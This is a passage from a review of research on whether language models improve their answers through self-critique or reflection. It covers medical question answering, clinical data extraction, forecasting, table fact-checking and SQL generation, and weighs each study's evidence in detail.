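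Researchers who survey all the studies on a question first screen the abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) tested a second pass on this task, using papers from eight surveys of drug treatments. An instruction-tuned model took a second look only when its first reply showed uncertainty, which happened for 22.2% of papers on average, from 6.5% for ADHD drugs to 32.7% for NSAIDs, a group of common painkillers. The second prompt also gave the model extra signals about uncertainty.

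The model changed no decisions on the second pass. Recall, the share of relevant papers it kept, was 0.90 with the second pass and 0.91 without it. Since the second pass changed nothing, this difference must come from the first. The paper concludes that such pipelines do not work with the current generation of models, which is a broad claim to base on one task. An abstract may also lack the detail needed to decide, in which case rereading it would not help.

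Models did change their ratings on film reviews, but the ratings got worse, which Tao and colleagues describe as a flattening of the distribution. A more targeted critique may do better. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that labels improved substantially when a critique step targeted the first-pass annotator's recurring errors, though someone presumably has to identify those errors first.

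### Questions that combine facts

*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) compared two sets of questions, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. In TruthfulQA, the model answers 817 questions from memory, each of which could lead it to repeat a common misconception. In HotpotQA, the model has to combine facts from Wikipedia passages in its prompt. For example, to give the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife, it has to use the facts that Miller's stage name was Ewan MacColl and that MacColl married Peggy Seeger, an American.

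Repeatedly asking a model to revise its answer can imply that the answer was wrong. To avoid this, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 critique four independent answers to each question and then combine the answers. As a control, they had the model combine the four answers without critiquing them. They repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

| Model and test | One answer | Four answers combined | Four answers with critiques |
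|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA (score) | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (accuracy) | 80.3% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA (score) | 60.9 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA (accuracy) | 61.0% | 62.9% | 57.5% |

The TruthfulQA score measures whether an answer resembles true reference answers more than false ones, so it is not quite a measure of accuracy. A cruder version that counts shared words also rose for GPT-3.5, from 57.5 to 60.8, but did not change for Llama 2. On HotpotQA, the task that requires combining facts, the critiques lowered GPT-3.5's score by about four points and Llama 2's by about three and a half. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

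Li and colleagues checked 1,000 HotpotQA answers by hand because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. GPT-3.5's exact-match score fell from 50.5% to 37.0%, more than three times the drop in its hand-checked score. Much of the exact-match drop probably came from rewording, so it greatly overstates the loss of accuracy.

The critique prompt may account for some of the real loss. It began "Please review and critique your previous response", the wording that lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy on exam questions by almost nine points in the comparison of review prompts. The sampling procedure also mattered. When each new answer followed the earlier ones, GPT-3.5's HotpotQA accuracy dropped to 69.7% without critiques and 71.9% with them. These figures suggest that repeated asking caused most of the drop and that the critiques reversed a little of it, although Li and colleagues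 see no significant difference between the two ways of sampling.

### The benefit on hard questions

A breakdown of the HotpotQA results provides the closest support for the hypothesis. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by human ratings of difficulty and by how many of GPT-3.5's four initial answers were right. On easy questions, critiques helped only when one of the four answers was right. On medium questions, they helped when one or none was right and usually hurt when two or more were. On hard questions, they mostly helped even when three were right and hurt only when all four were.

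Few easy questions had mostly wrong answers, so the researchers created more such cases. They changed one detail in each passage, such as making Seeger French, collected GPT-3.5's answers to the altered text, and mixed these with genuine answers until each question had ten. The critiques now stopped helping once about 20% of the answers were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

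The effect of the review varied with question difficulty even among questions with equally many right first answers, so the number of errors left to fix cannot explain the difference.

Another possible explanation is that the model's final answer tended to follow the majority of the ten answers without critiques, and did so less often with them. Suppose three answers are right and the other seven share the same mistake. Following the majority is always wrong, while picking one of the ten at random is right 30% of the time. If seven answers are right, following the majority is always right, while a random pick is right 70% of the time. Making the model follow the majority less often therefore helps when fewer than half the answers are right and hurts when more than half are, whether or not the critiques contain any insight.

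That would explain the hard questions but not the lower turning point on easy ones. Perhaps the model can find the answer to an easy question in the passages during the final call, even when the ten earlier answers are poor, so the critiques add little. If so, the difference between easy and hard questions comes partly from the control rather than from better reviewing.

The planted errors also contradicted the real passages, so the model could catch them by comparing the two. The breakdown does not reverse the overall result, because GPT-3.5 was already right about most questions, and critiques did harm on those. Reviewing only the questions with shaky first answers would require knowing which those are. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate its own understanding from −5 to 5 on 20 questions where all ten answers were wrong and 20 where all ten were right. It typically gave itself a 4 or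 5 on both sets.

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral dissertation, presents this experiment again. It is the same evidence and counts once.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a later benchmark, found the opposite effect on HotpotQA. Self-Refine raised the average accuracy of several models from 80.8% to 85.5%. GPT-3.5 had started from almost the same accuracy, so it had about as many errors available to fix. The different outcome must therefore reflect a higher fix rate, a lower break rate or both.

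In the same benchmark, the largest gain was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where the score rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. The score on everyday knowledge rose by only 1.1 points. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A first-pass score below that suggests a problem other than difficult science, such as replies without a usable answer. A second pass could fix this without correcting any reasoning, so the large gain may not be strong support for the hypothesis.

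### Exam vignettes and research abstracts

Medical questions allow a comparison between two kinds of demanding text. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model first answered using a chain of thought. It was then shown its answer and reasoning, told to check for factual errors or logical flaws, and either accepted the answer or wrote a new one. This review could be repeated up to ten times. If the model never accepted an answer, a majority vote over all its answers decided the result.

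| Test | Questions | GPT-4o, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The changes are small. After the review, GPT-4o answered two fewer questions correctly on HeadQA, about 13 more on MedQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA. It is hard to say how much of this is chance without knowing how many wrong answers the review corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. However, both models improved on MedQA and got worse on PubMedQA.

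Accuracy did not improve steadily with more rounds. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed over ten rounds, GPT-4o-mini's rose and fell on MedQA, and both models' accuracy stayed nearly flat on PubMedQA. The models usually stopped early, and GPT-4o approved its first answer on over 85% of the questions in every set. On PubMedQA, it gave about 29 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it must have approved at least 14 of them, or nearly half.

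Zhan and colleagues suggest that the tests differ in the kind of reasoning they require. To answer an exam vignette, the reader must link symptoms, history and test results to a diagnosis and then rule out rivals. In an invented example, a man of 58 has a clear chest X-ray, no fever and a dry cough that began two months after he started lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A model that first answers "pneumonia" can recheck that answer against the X-ray and temperature, neither of which fits, and then take the new drug into account. The examiner included those details to separate the right option from the wrong ones, so the model can use them as a checklist.

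Answering a question from an abstract requires a judgement about evidence. Suppose a trial of 60 patients reports 20% less pain with a treatment, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance. If the question is whether the treatment reduces pain, a reader could defend "yes", "no" or "maybe" without misreading the abstract. Rereading the numbers during the review does not settle how strong the evidence must be to count as a "yes". GPT-4o did no better on PubMedQA than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, which also suggests that greater medical knowledge would not fix most of these errors.

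This explanation fits the results, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it. They could have done so by sorting the questions in each set according to whether the text contains a detail that rules out the wrong answer.

### Advice from incomplete descriptions

People who describe their symptoms online often leave out what a doctor would ask about. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten OpenAI models on 45 real descriptions by laypeople. For each case, the models chose between emergency care, a non-urgent doctor's appointment and self-care. Two physicians agreed on the right choice for each case. The models answered every case ten times with each of three prompts.

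The default prompt asked only for the classification. The other two came from research on how people decide under uncertainty. The recognition-primed prompt told the model to check whether the situation resembled a typical case, recall the usual decision, imagine carrying it out, and modify it if it would not work. The data-frame prompt told the model to form an interpretation, look for details that did not fit, and consider other interpretations.

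Both prompts shape the model's reasoning before it answers, so there is no first answer to keep or change and no fix rate or break rate. Questioning a first interpretation is still close to what a staged review prompt asks for. The comparison is between whole prompts, as with Metacognitive Prompting on contract clauses.

| Average over ten models | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
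| All 45 cases | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Emergency (2 cases) | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Doctor's appointment (30 cases) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-care (13 cases) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |

Almost all of the gain came from self-care cases. The models were too cautious by default, and in 88% of all errors they recommended more urgent care than necessary. The longer prompts made them somewhat less cautious. For example, with the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0% to 43.8% on self-care cases but fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on cases that needed an appointment.

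The averages are less impressive than they look, because 30 of the 45 cases call for an appointment. A program that always recommended one would be right 66.7% of the time, which beats the default prompt and equals the data-frame prompt. That program would also miss both emergencies, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

Kopka and Feufel point out that reasoning models improved too, so the benefit did not come only from giving a model room to reason before it answered. OpenAI's o3 rose from 70.7% to 75.1% with the recognition-primed prompt and 76.2% with the data-frame prompt. But neither prompt reliably helped GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study. Its reasoning version went from 52.0% to 53.1% and 51.8% respectively, and it almost never recommended self-care with any prompt. Agreement across the ten runs did not improve either. The median Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement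 and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.77 with the default prompt, 0.72 with the recognition-primed prompt and 0.75 with the data-frame prompt.

### Reports in which the facts constrain each other

The clearest gains on clinical text come from a task with many connected answers. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes*, Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2026) had models fill in standard fields from cancer reports. For example, a model might record that the tumour reaches the edge of the removed tissue and also that the nearest edge is 0.3 cm away. These statements cannot both be true, so the model can detect an error before identifying which field to change.

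In each round, the model receives the report, relevant sections of medical guidelines and its answers from earlier rounds. It checks for conflicts between a field and the report or between two fields, then fills in the fields again. The loop stops when the answers repeat.

| Reports | Model | What the model extracts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 217 on colorectal cancer | Llama 3.3 70B | Eight categories, such as tumour site (F1) | 0.828 | 0.911 |
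| The same 217 | Llama 3.3 70B | Four measurements, exactly right | 80.6% | 89.5% |
| 200 on Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer | GPT-5.1 | Staining pattern of the protein CD99 | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| 100 on lung cancer | Llama 3.3 | Tumour stage | 68.0% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.1's result matters most for current practice, because even this reasoning model from late 2025 gained almost six points. The 15-point gain on lung cancer stage is harder to attribute to reflection itself. A published table gives the stage for each combination of tumour size and extent, lymph node involvement and distant spread. Accuracy rose by only 4 points on the tumour and 6 on the lymph nodes, so much of the gain on stage may come from applying the table consistently, which a short program could do.

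In one colorectal report, the review corrected two of the model's errors and missed a third. The model had recorded that all edges of the specimen were free of cancer, although the report said that the growth "extends to distal margin". It had also mistaken one of the tumour's dimensions for its distance from an edge. The review corrected both errors, but it left the tumour's site as the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine. The tumour was in the next section of the colon, which the model had to infer by using the specimen's length to work out where its far end lay.

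In another report, the specimen was 27 cm long and the tumour began 15 cm from the near end. The cecum is at most 9 cm long, so the tumour had to be beyond it. The model placed the tumour in the cecum because of a sentence about a perforation there, and no number of reviews changed its answer. No sentence in the report contradicted the wrong site, so finding the error would have required a calculation that the model had not done for its first answer.

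The experiment does not show how much the critique itself contributed. Both passes used the same guidelines, so a difference in guidelines cannot explain the gain. But the first pass asked about one field at a time, while the review showed the model its answers to the other fields and gave examples of inconsistencies. A first pass that filled in all the fields together, with those examples in its prompt, might have achieved some of the gain. The experiment also did not compare the review with regenerating the answers without a critique or taking a vote among several answers.

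The measurements stopped changing after round 3, but predictions for 24 of the 217 colorectal reports were still switching back and forth after round 10, usually between two values of one field. The scores leave out fields for which the report gave no clear answer, so only about half of the reports counted for tumour extent.

### Relations across a long document

A similar approach works on longer texts. In *Cognitive Mirroring for DocRE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every relation between the people, places and organisations in a document, such as which city lies in which country. The facts behind one relation can be many sentences apart. A relation counts as correct only if the model gets both parties and the type of relation right.

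The review has two parts. In one, the model turns its list of relations back into a paragraph and compares this with the original document to see what is missing. In the other, a program checks the list against logical rules. For example, a city can belong to only one country, so if the list gives a city two, the program prompts the model to choose one.

On DocRED, a standard test set, two rounds of review raised GPT-4o's F1 from 46.4 to 69.6 and GPT-3.5's from 43.1 to 62.6. The first pass had missed many items, and a review that can add them has more room to help than one that can only confirm or change a single label. Some of the feedback also came from outside the model, since people wrote some of the rules and a method that finds frequent patterns in labeled documents produced others.

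Han and colleagues are among the few to compare their review with repeated sampling. A method that extracts relations five times and merges the results had scored 67.5 on DocRED with GPT-4o, 2.1 points less than the review. But when they ran that method themselves on a corrected version of the dataset, it scored 41.7 and the review scored 64.8. Because the gap was 2 points on one version and 23 on the other, despite such similar data, the size of the review's advantage over repeated sampling is unclear.

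They also split the documents by how densely connected their facts were:

| GPT-4o, DocRED | First pass (F1) | After two rounds (F1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely connected documents | 46.0 | 70.6 | 24.7 |
| Sparsely connected documents | 46.9 | 68.5 | 21.7 |

The two groups started within a point of each other, so their starting scores do not explain the difference in gain. The corrected dataset showed the same pattern, with gaps of about 2 points. This favors the hypothesis, but the results come from single runs, and a document with more relations also gives the program more pairs to test against its rules.

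### Forecasts and invented questions

Reasoning demand can also be high when there is little or no text to reread. In Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues' *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), models gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after their training data ended. One question was whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of the year. The models had only the question and their general knowledge.

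The researchers compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Reliable difference? |
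|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | −0.011 | No |
| Metacognition | −0.005 | No |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | No |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | Yes, worse |

All of these are single prompts, so they test reflection during the answer, not in a separate second pass. The prompt to propose, evaluate and select made forecasts more extreme, increasing their average distance from 50% from 13.4 to 17.5 percentage points. This alone does not explain the harm, because chain of thought made forecasts almost as extreme without harming them. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried longer prompts, including one that had the model reflect on the case for both yes and no. None of these prompts reliably improved the forecasts.

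Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to produce new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The rules barred the models from reusing puzzles from published versions of the test. The models invented new items in the generation task and chose existing trick questions from elsewhere in the search task.

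Three language models judged every item, and an item failed if any of them found a violation. The model that had attempted the failed items then explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself, and tried them again.

| Task | Items passing at first | After reflection | Share of failed items fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 17.2% | 28.1% | 13% |
| Search | 28.9% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | 27% |

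The judges selected the items to redo, so the reflection had external feedback and could not spoil an item that had passed. Even so, 484 of the 567 second attempts that failed (85.36%) failed in the same way as before. Most of this repetition would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Random draws from the same mix would have repeated the original failure 74.7% of the time, about 11 percentage points less than the observed rate.

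In one failure on the search task, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the original items. On its second attempt, the model chose the same riddle and gave the same justification.

Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third, a full explanation of the failure, did slightly better. Weatherhead and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to trying again. Models marketed for their reasoning gained no more than the others. The pass rates are somewhat noisy because the judges and human checkers agreed only moderately.

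The result on writing puzzles is relevant to the argument that hard tasks gain more because they leave more errors to fix, though writing puzzles is not a prediction task. Generation had more failures than search but gained a third as much, because so few of its failures could be fixed.

### More reasoning and more to check

Comparing these studies reveals little about the effect of reasoning demand, because their models, prompts and scoring differ as well as their tasks. Comparisons within a study are more informative, but their results conflict. Critiques helped GPT-3.5 over a wider range of starting accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions, and review helped slightly more on documents with denser relations. But review helped much less with inventing puzzles, the more open of the two writing tasks, than with finding them.

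The number of facts a reader must combine may matter less than whether the extra facts restrict the answer or only add steps. A tumour's recorded distance from an edge, for example, rules out a tumour at that edge, and each such restriction gives the review another chance to detect a conflict. Extra facts can also add steps without restricting the answer, as in the calculation that located the tumour beyond the cecum. If the model skipped one of those steps in the first pass, the review has no conflict to detect.

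An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations using two notes about the woman who fell. Both would require the same number of inferences to conclude that she had run out of apixaban. In one, the only evidence would be the dispensing date and the number of tablets. The other would add her daughter's remark that the box was empty. If reviews help because a task needs more reasoning, they should help about equally on both notes. If they help because the text contradicts a wrong answer, they should help more on the note with the empty box, even though it is easier to read.

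## What the review does on tables and records, and how to compare the two

If a review helps by finding something in the input that contradicts the first answer, it should work well on tables and records, where each fact has its own field. The largest tests on patient records can't show whether it does, because the model has to predict what happened to the patient afterwards, which no field contains.

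### Predicting outcomes from hospital records

In *ClinicalBench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models three such tasks: predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether the patient would be readmitted, and whether the stay would last less than one week, one to two weeks, or longer. The cases came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Both store diagnoses, procedures and drugs as codes, which the researchers translated into words for the models. The study first appeared in November 2024, and its models are now outdated. The prompt comparison used two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Meditron, a model with extra training on medical text.

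The table shows F1 scores for a prompt that only asks for the answer and for a self-reflection prompt. XGBoost is a conventional machine-learning program trained on other patients' records.

| | Stay, MIMIC-III | Stay, MIMIC-IV | Death, MIMIC-III | Death, MIMIC-IV | Readmission, MIMIC-III | Readmission, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4 → 25.9 | 16.1 → 17.5 | 25.8 → 24.1 | 14.4 → 14.3 | 13.8 → 15.7 | 25.4 → 22.8 |
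| Llama 3 70B | 18.9 → 25.7 | 21.8 → 26.3 | 29.8 → 21.1 | 17.8 → 7.3 | 13.7 → 13.8 | 22.0 → 25.1 |
| Meditron 7B | 35.9 → 18.4 | 27.5 → 10.4 | 20.8 → 20.5 | 6.6 → 6.6 | 13.8 → 13.8 | 24.9 → 24.9 |
| Meditron 70B | 27.2 → 17.7 | 34.5 → 13.5 | 46.2 → 0.0 | 34.5 → 0.0 | 9.6 → 0.0 | 9.9 → 1.7 |
| XGBoost | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 18.8 | 27.0 |

Self-reflection raised the score in 8 of the 24 comparisons, lowered it in 15 and left one unchanged. The losses were also larger. The biggest gain was 6.8 points, while Meditron 70B lost 21.5 points on average.

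F1 makes these changes hard to interpret. About 12% of the MIMIC-III patients died in hospital, so a program that predicted death for everyone would have an F1 of about 21. One that predicted survival for everyone would have an F1 of 0, despite being right about 88% of patients. Llama 3 70B's drop to 21.1 therefore suggests that it began to predict death for nearly everyone. Meditron 70B's drop to 0 means that it no longer identified any deaths. It may have predicted survival for everyone, in which case its accuracy may even have risen, or its replies may have become unusable, in which case the drop is little evidence of how well it judged the patients.

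Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, tested newer models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the same two databases. They chose seven outcomes, including death, sepsis and kidney injury. Their reflection prompt had the model give a probability, then "a concise reflection", then the probability again, all in one call. The prompt did not specify what to check.

The paper reports that self-reflection beat the plain prompt in 38 cases, but it does not give the total number of comparisons. Six models and seven outcomes make 42 comparisons for each type of score on each database. The paper plots three types of score for MIMIC-III and two for MIMIC-IV, making 126 comparisons on MIMIC-III and 210 in total. Self-reflection therefore did better in 30% of comparisons if the 38 cases come only from MIMIC-III, and in 18% if they come from all the plots.

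This calculation assumes that Wang and colleagues counted each model separately. They evidently did so elsewhere, since they report 18 wins for another prompt on one score, and there are only seven outcomes. If they had pooled the six models, there would also be 42 comparisons (seven outcomes, three scores and two databases), and 38 wins would be nearly all of them. That would fit poorly with their conclusion that no prompt improved results consistently across tasks and models.

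The paper doesn't report the margins by which self-reflection won. The gains it does report came from other prompts and were mostly for readmission, where the models started out no better than chance. Those predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. On MIMIC-III, Gemini-2-Pro scored 0.485 with the plain prompt, and worked examples added 0.077. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.733. No language model matched the conventional methods on any outcome with any prompt.

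### Checking facts against a table

A review has a fairer chance of helping when a table can settle the question. *Reasoning Factual Knowledge in Structured Data with Large Language Models* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduces StructFact, a set of 8,340 such questions built from Wikipedia tables and lists. The model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure enough". For illustration, a laboratory table might show a white blood cell count of 15,000 beside a normal range of 4,000 to 11,000, and the question would be whether the count is normal.

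For the review, the researchers gave the model the table, the question and its own answer, and prompted it to give feedback, suggest corrections or additional information, and finish with a refined answer. They ran one round of this and also tried a majority vote over several answers.

| Model (2024) | One answer | After review | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 55.4% | 60.8% |
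| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 43.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.9% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

All four models were less accurate after the review, even though they had the evidence. GPT-4o-mini answered about 450 fewer questions correctly, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

Caution may explain part of the loss. "Yes" is the right answer to 62% of the questions and "not sure enough" to only 3%, so a model that becomes harder to convince will lose points. A prompt that asks what additional information would help could well make a model more cautious. Huang and colleagues show a similar effect with a chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-4 Turbo was asked whether the Khotan Mosque was completed in 1870 and is in Khotan, Xinjiang, and it answered that it was not sure, because the table gave the country but not the city.

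Comparing the five types of question gives a rough test of whether reviews help on structured input when a question demands more reasoning. All four models got worse on multi-hop questions, which require facts from several places, such as two tables. The average loss was 4.2 points, the largest of any type, compared with 3.2 on arithmetic questions and 1.8 on questions about times and places. This suggests that demanding reasoning is not enough by itself to make reviews useful.

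### Counting with code

Some questions about tables are hard only because there is a lot to keep track of. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) made small tables, with 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, from records of emergency visits to hospitals in New York. The models had to count the rows that met one condition, or several conditions with exclusions. For example, a hospital administrator might ask how many urgent patients arrived by ambulance and were not admitted.

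On the task with several conditions, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time with a plain prompt and 77.4% with a chain of thought. When the researchers had it write a short Python program and ran it on the table, nearly all the answers were correct. The program test had only 50 trials per model, compared with 1,250 for each of the other prompts. Even a perfect score on 50 trials is compatible with a true accuracy of about 93%, but that would still be far above 77.4%.

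More reasoning is a poor remedy here because accuracy falls as the table grows. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. Extra rows reduced accuracy much more than extra columns did. If the model made independent errors on each row, and any error made the count wrong, 95% accuracy on 5 rows would imply 77% on 25 rows. The actual decline was steeper, perhaps because the model also made errors in its running total.

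The study did not test a review, but in one the model would have to go through the same rows and keep the same running total, so its second answer might differ from the first without being more reliable. With a program, the model only has to state the conditions correctly, and the program applies them the same way to row 25 as to row 1.

Writing a program introduces its own errors. With a chain of thought, Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.8%, better than GPT-4o, but 98% of its replies in the program test failed to follow the required format. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning made format errors in 34% to 50% of cases. These errors are easier to detect than a wrong count, because a program that doesn't run produces an error message.

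### Feedback from a database

Error messages can also drive a review. Jain and Shrivastava (2026), in *Reflect-SQL*, applied this idea to BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. After finding the relevant tables, their system works like this:

1. The model writes a query.
2. The database checks whether the query is valid SQL. If it isn't, the error message goes back to the model, which corrects the query.
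3. A language model scores how well the query matches the question. A low score sends the query back with criticism.
4. The database runs the query, and a language model judges whether the result answers the question. If it does not, the process starts again with an explanation of what went wrong.

One question asked for the three lowest rates of free-meal eligibility in a type of school. The first query divided the number of eligible students by enrollment and returned empty values. From this, the system inferred that some schools had zero or missing enrollment and added a condition to exclude them. Neither the question nor the query mentioned those schools, so the only evidence of them came from running the query.

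| Accuracy, without → with reflection | Simple | Moderate | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.2% → 89.0% | 45.3% → 50.7% | 24.1% → 32.4% | 64.9% → 72.0% |
| o1-preview | 69.4% → 75.9% | 40.5% → 48.5% | 15.9% → 18.6% | 55.7% → 62.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 62.9% → 73.6% | 40.5% → 46.6% | 12.4% → 17.2% | 51.9% → 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 30.7% → 43.6% | 13.5% → 21.6% | 0.0% → 3.4% | 22.6% → 35.0% |

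These are among the clearest gains on structured data, and they extend to reasoning models. But three of the four models gained least on the challenging questions, where there were the most errors to fix. Reflection reduced wrong answers by 19% to 41% on simple questions, but by only 3% to 11% on challenging ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is the easiest case to interpret because it got no challenging question right at first. The review therefore couldn't turn any right answers wrong, and it fixed 3.4% of the wrong ones. A database can report that a query failed or returned nothing, but it can't detect when a query runs without error and answers a different question. Such errors are probably more common when the question is complicated.

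The gains also come from more than database feedback, since the full system rewrites vague questions, searches repeatedly for the right tables, and improves its column descriptions after successful queries. Jain and Shrivastava removed parts of the system in a separate test with another DeepSeek model. Accuracy dropped from 55.8% to 50.6% without the loop that checks and corrects the query, and to 52.5% without the check on the result. Both parts combine database output with a language model's judgements, so the test does not isolate the database's contribution.

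In *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from failed requests to other software, agents recovered more often when the error message explained the problem in plain English than when it was generic. This was true of all the models tested. Putting the explanation into a structured format helped two Anthropic models further. With GPT-4o-mini, the additional gain was 13 points, which could easily be chance with 30 trials.

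A clinical note provides no such feedback. If a model reads "switched her to apixaban" as proof that the patient was taking the drug, no error message appears. A table pasted into a prompt provides no feedback either, which may be why the StructFact reviews failed while the database reviews succeeded. The advantage comes from being able to run code on the data, which fields make possible.

### Why the gains are not comparable

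Llama 3.3 70B gained about nine points when it reviewed measurements it had extracted from cancer reports, while Llama 3 70B lost about nine when it reviewed its predictions of death from MIMIC-III records. This contrast is weak evidence that reviews suit free text, because almost everything else about the two results differs too.

The cancer reports state the measurements, or at least the facts they are based on. A hospital record from the first day does not state whether the patient later died, so the model can read the record correctly and still be wrong. More careful reading can reduce extraction errors, but it cannot remove uncertainty about the future. With the cancer reports, the model could also check related answers against each other, while it had no related answers to check each hospital prediction against.

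The studies also differ in their answers and scores. Changing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, but changing a wrong measurement may only produce another wrong one. The cancer study counted exact matches, while the hospital study used F1, which can fall sharply even as accuracy rises, and AUROC, which can stay the same even when every answer changes. This would happen if a review added five percentage points to every patient's risk. A fix rate can only be calculated from answers that are either right or wrong, so someone has to pick a cut-off before calculating one from probabilities.

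First-pass accuracy differs across these tests, and that alone can determine whether the same review helps or hurts. Results vary widely even among free-text tasks, with opposite outcomes on exam questions and research abstracts.

Some of the "structured" results do not involve tables. Chen and colleagues gave their models codes converted into words. Wang and colleagues tested reflection only with a format they call narrative serialization. They describe it as coherent, readable prose, but their templates contain headings followed by lists, such as "Heart Rate=120.0; Systolic Blood Pressure=111.0". Their reflection results therefore apply to text that is between a record and a note.

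This could affect the comparison in either direction. Chen and colleagues argue that clean descriptions of codes make language models look better than they would on real notes, which contain abbreviations and inconsistencies. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that results based on such descriptions may underestimate what the models could do with authentic notes. Both are plausible, since a real note adds noise but may also explain why a doctor was worried.

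### Changing the form and keeping the content

A fair comparison would present the same facts in two forms. A few studies have come close, but none included a review.

*PHENO-RAG* (Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2025) used 489 clinical reports on patients with liver cancer. Eight models received each report either as written or as a structured summary of key facts, such as the size of the largest tumour and a score for liver function. They then chose a treatment, rated the complexity of the case and decided whether a team of specialists should discuss it. The models did better with the structured summary in all 72 comparisons.

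The size of the advantage depended on the rest of the prompt. These are the results for treatment choice with the best model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B:

| Prompt | Report as written | Structured summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 28.8% | 38.0% | 9.2 points |
| With ten worked examples | 43.4% | 46.8% | 3.5 points |
| With examples and passages from guidelines | 55.0% | 86.5% | 31.5 points |

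However, the content changed along with the form. The summary kept the facts that specialists consider relevant and dropped everything else, so it removed distractions along with the prose. It also contained some errors, because a language model and a pattern-matching program extracted the facts. In the last row, the system used the case description to search for relevant guideline passages, so changing the form could also change which passages the model received. The difference of 31.5 points combines all these effects.

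Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, made a cleaner change. Their models had to decide, from records of a patient's first visit to a Nigerian clinic, whether the patient had a viral illness. The records were in JSON, with coded fields such as "sex_crf": 2. To find out whether the format was hurting performance, the researchers converted each field to a sentence, such as "The patient is female." This made no difference.

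That result is weaker than it sounds, because without extra context none of the models did better than guessing, whereas conventional programs reached about 80%. If a model can't extract useful signal from the facts, their format will hardly matter. The conversion also removes the step of looking up what code 2 means, and it can introduce errors. In the paper's own example, the code for the general outpatient department becomes "A&E", the emergency department. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but the same slip in the data would change the content.

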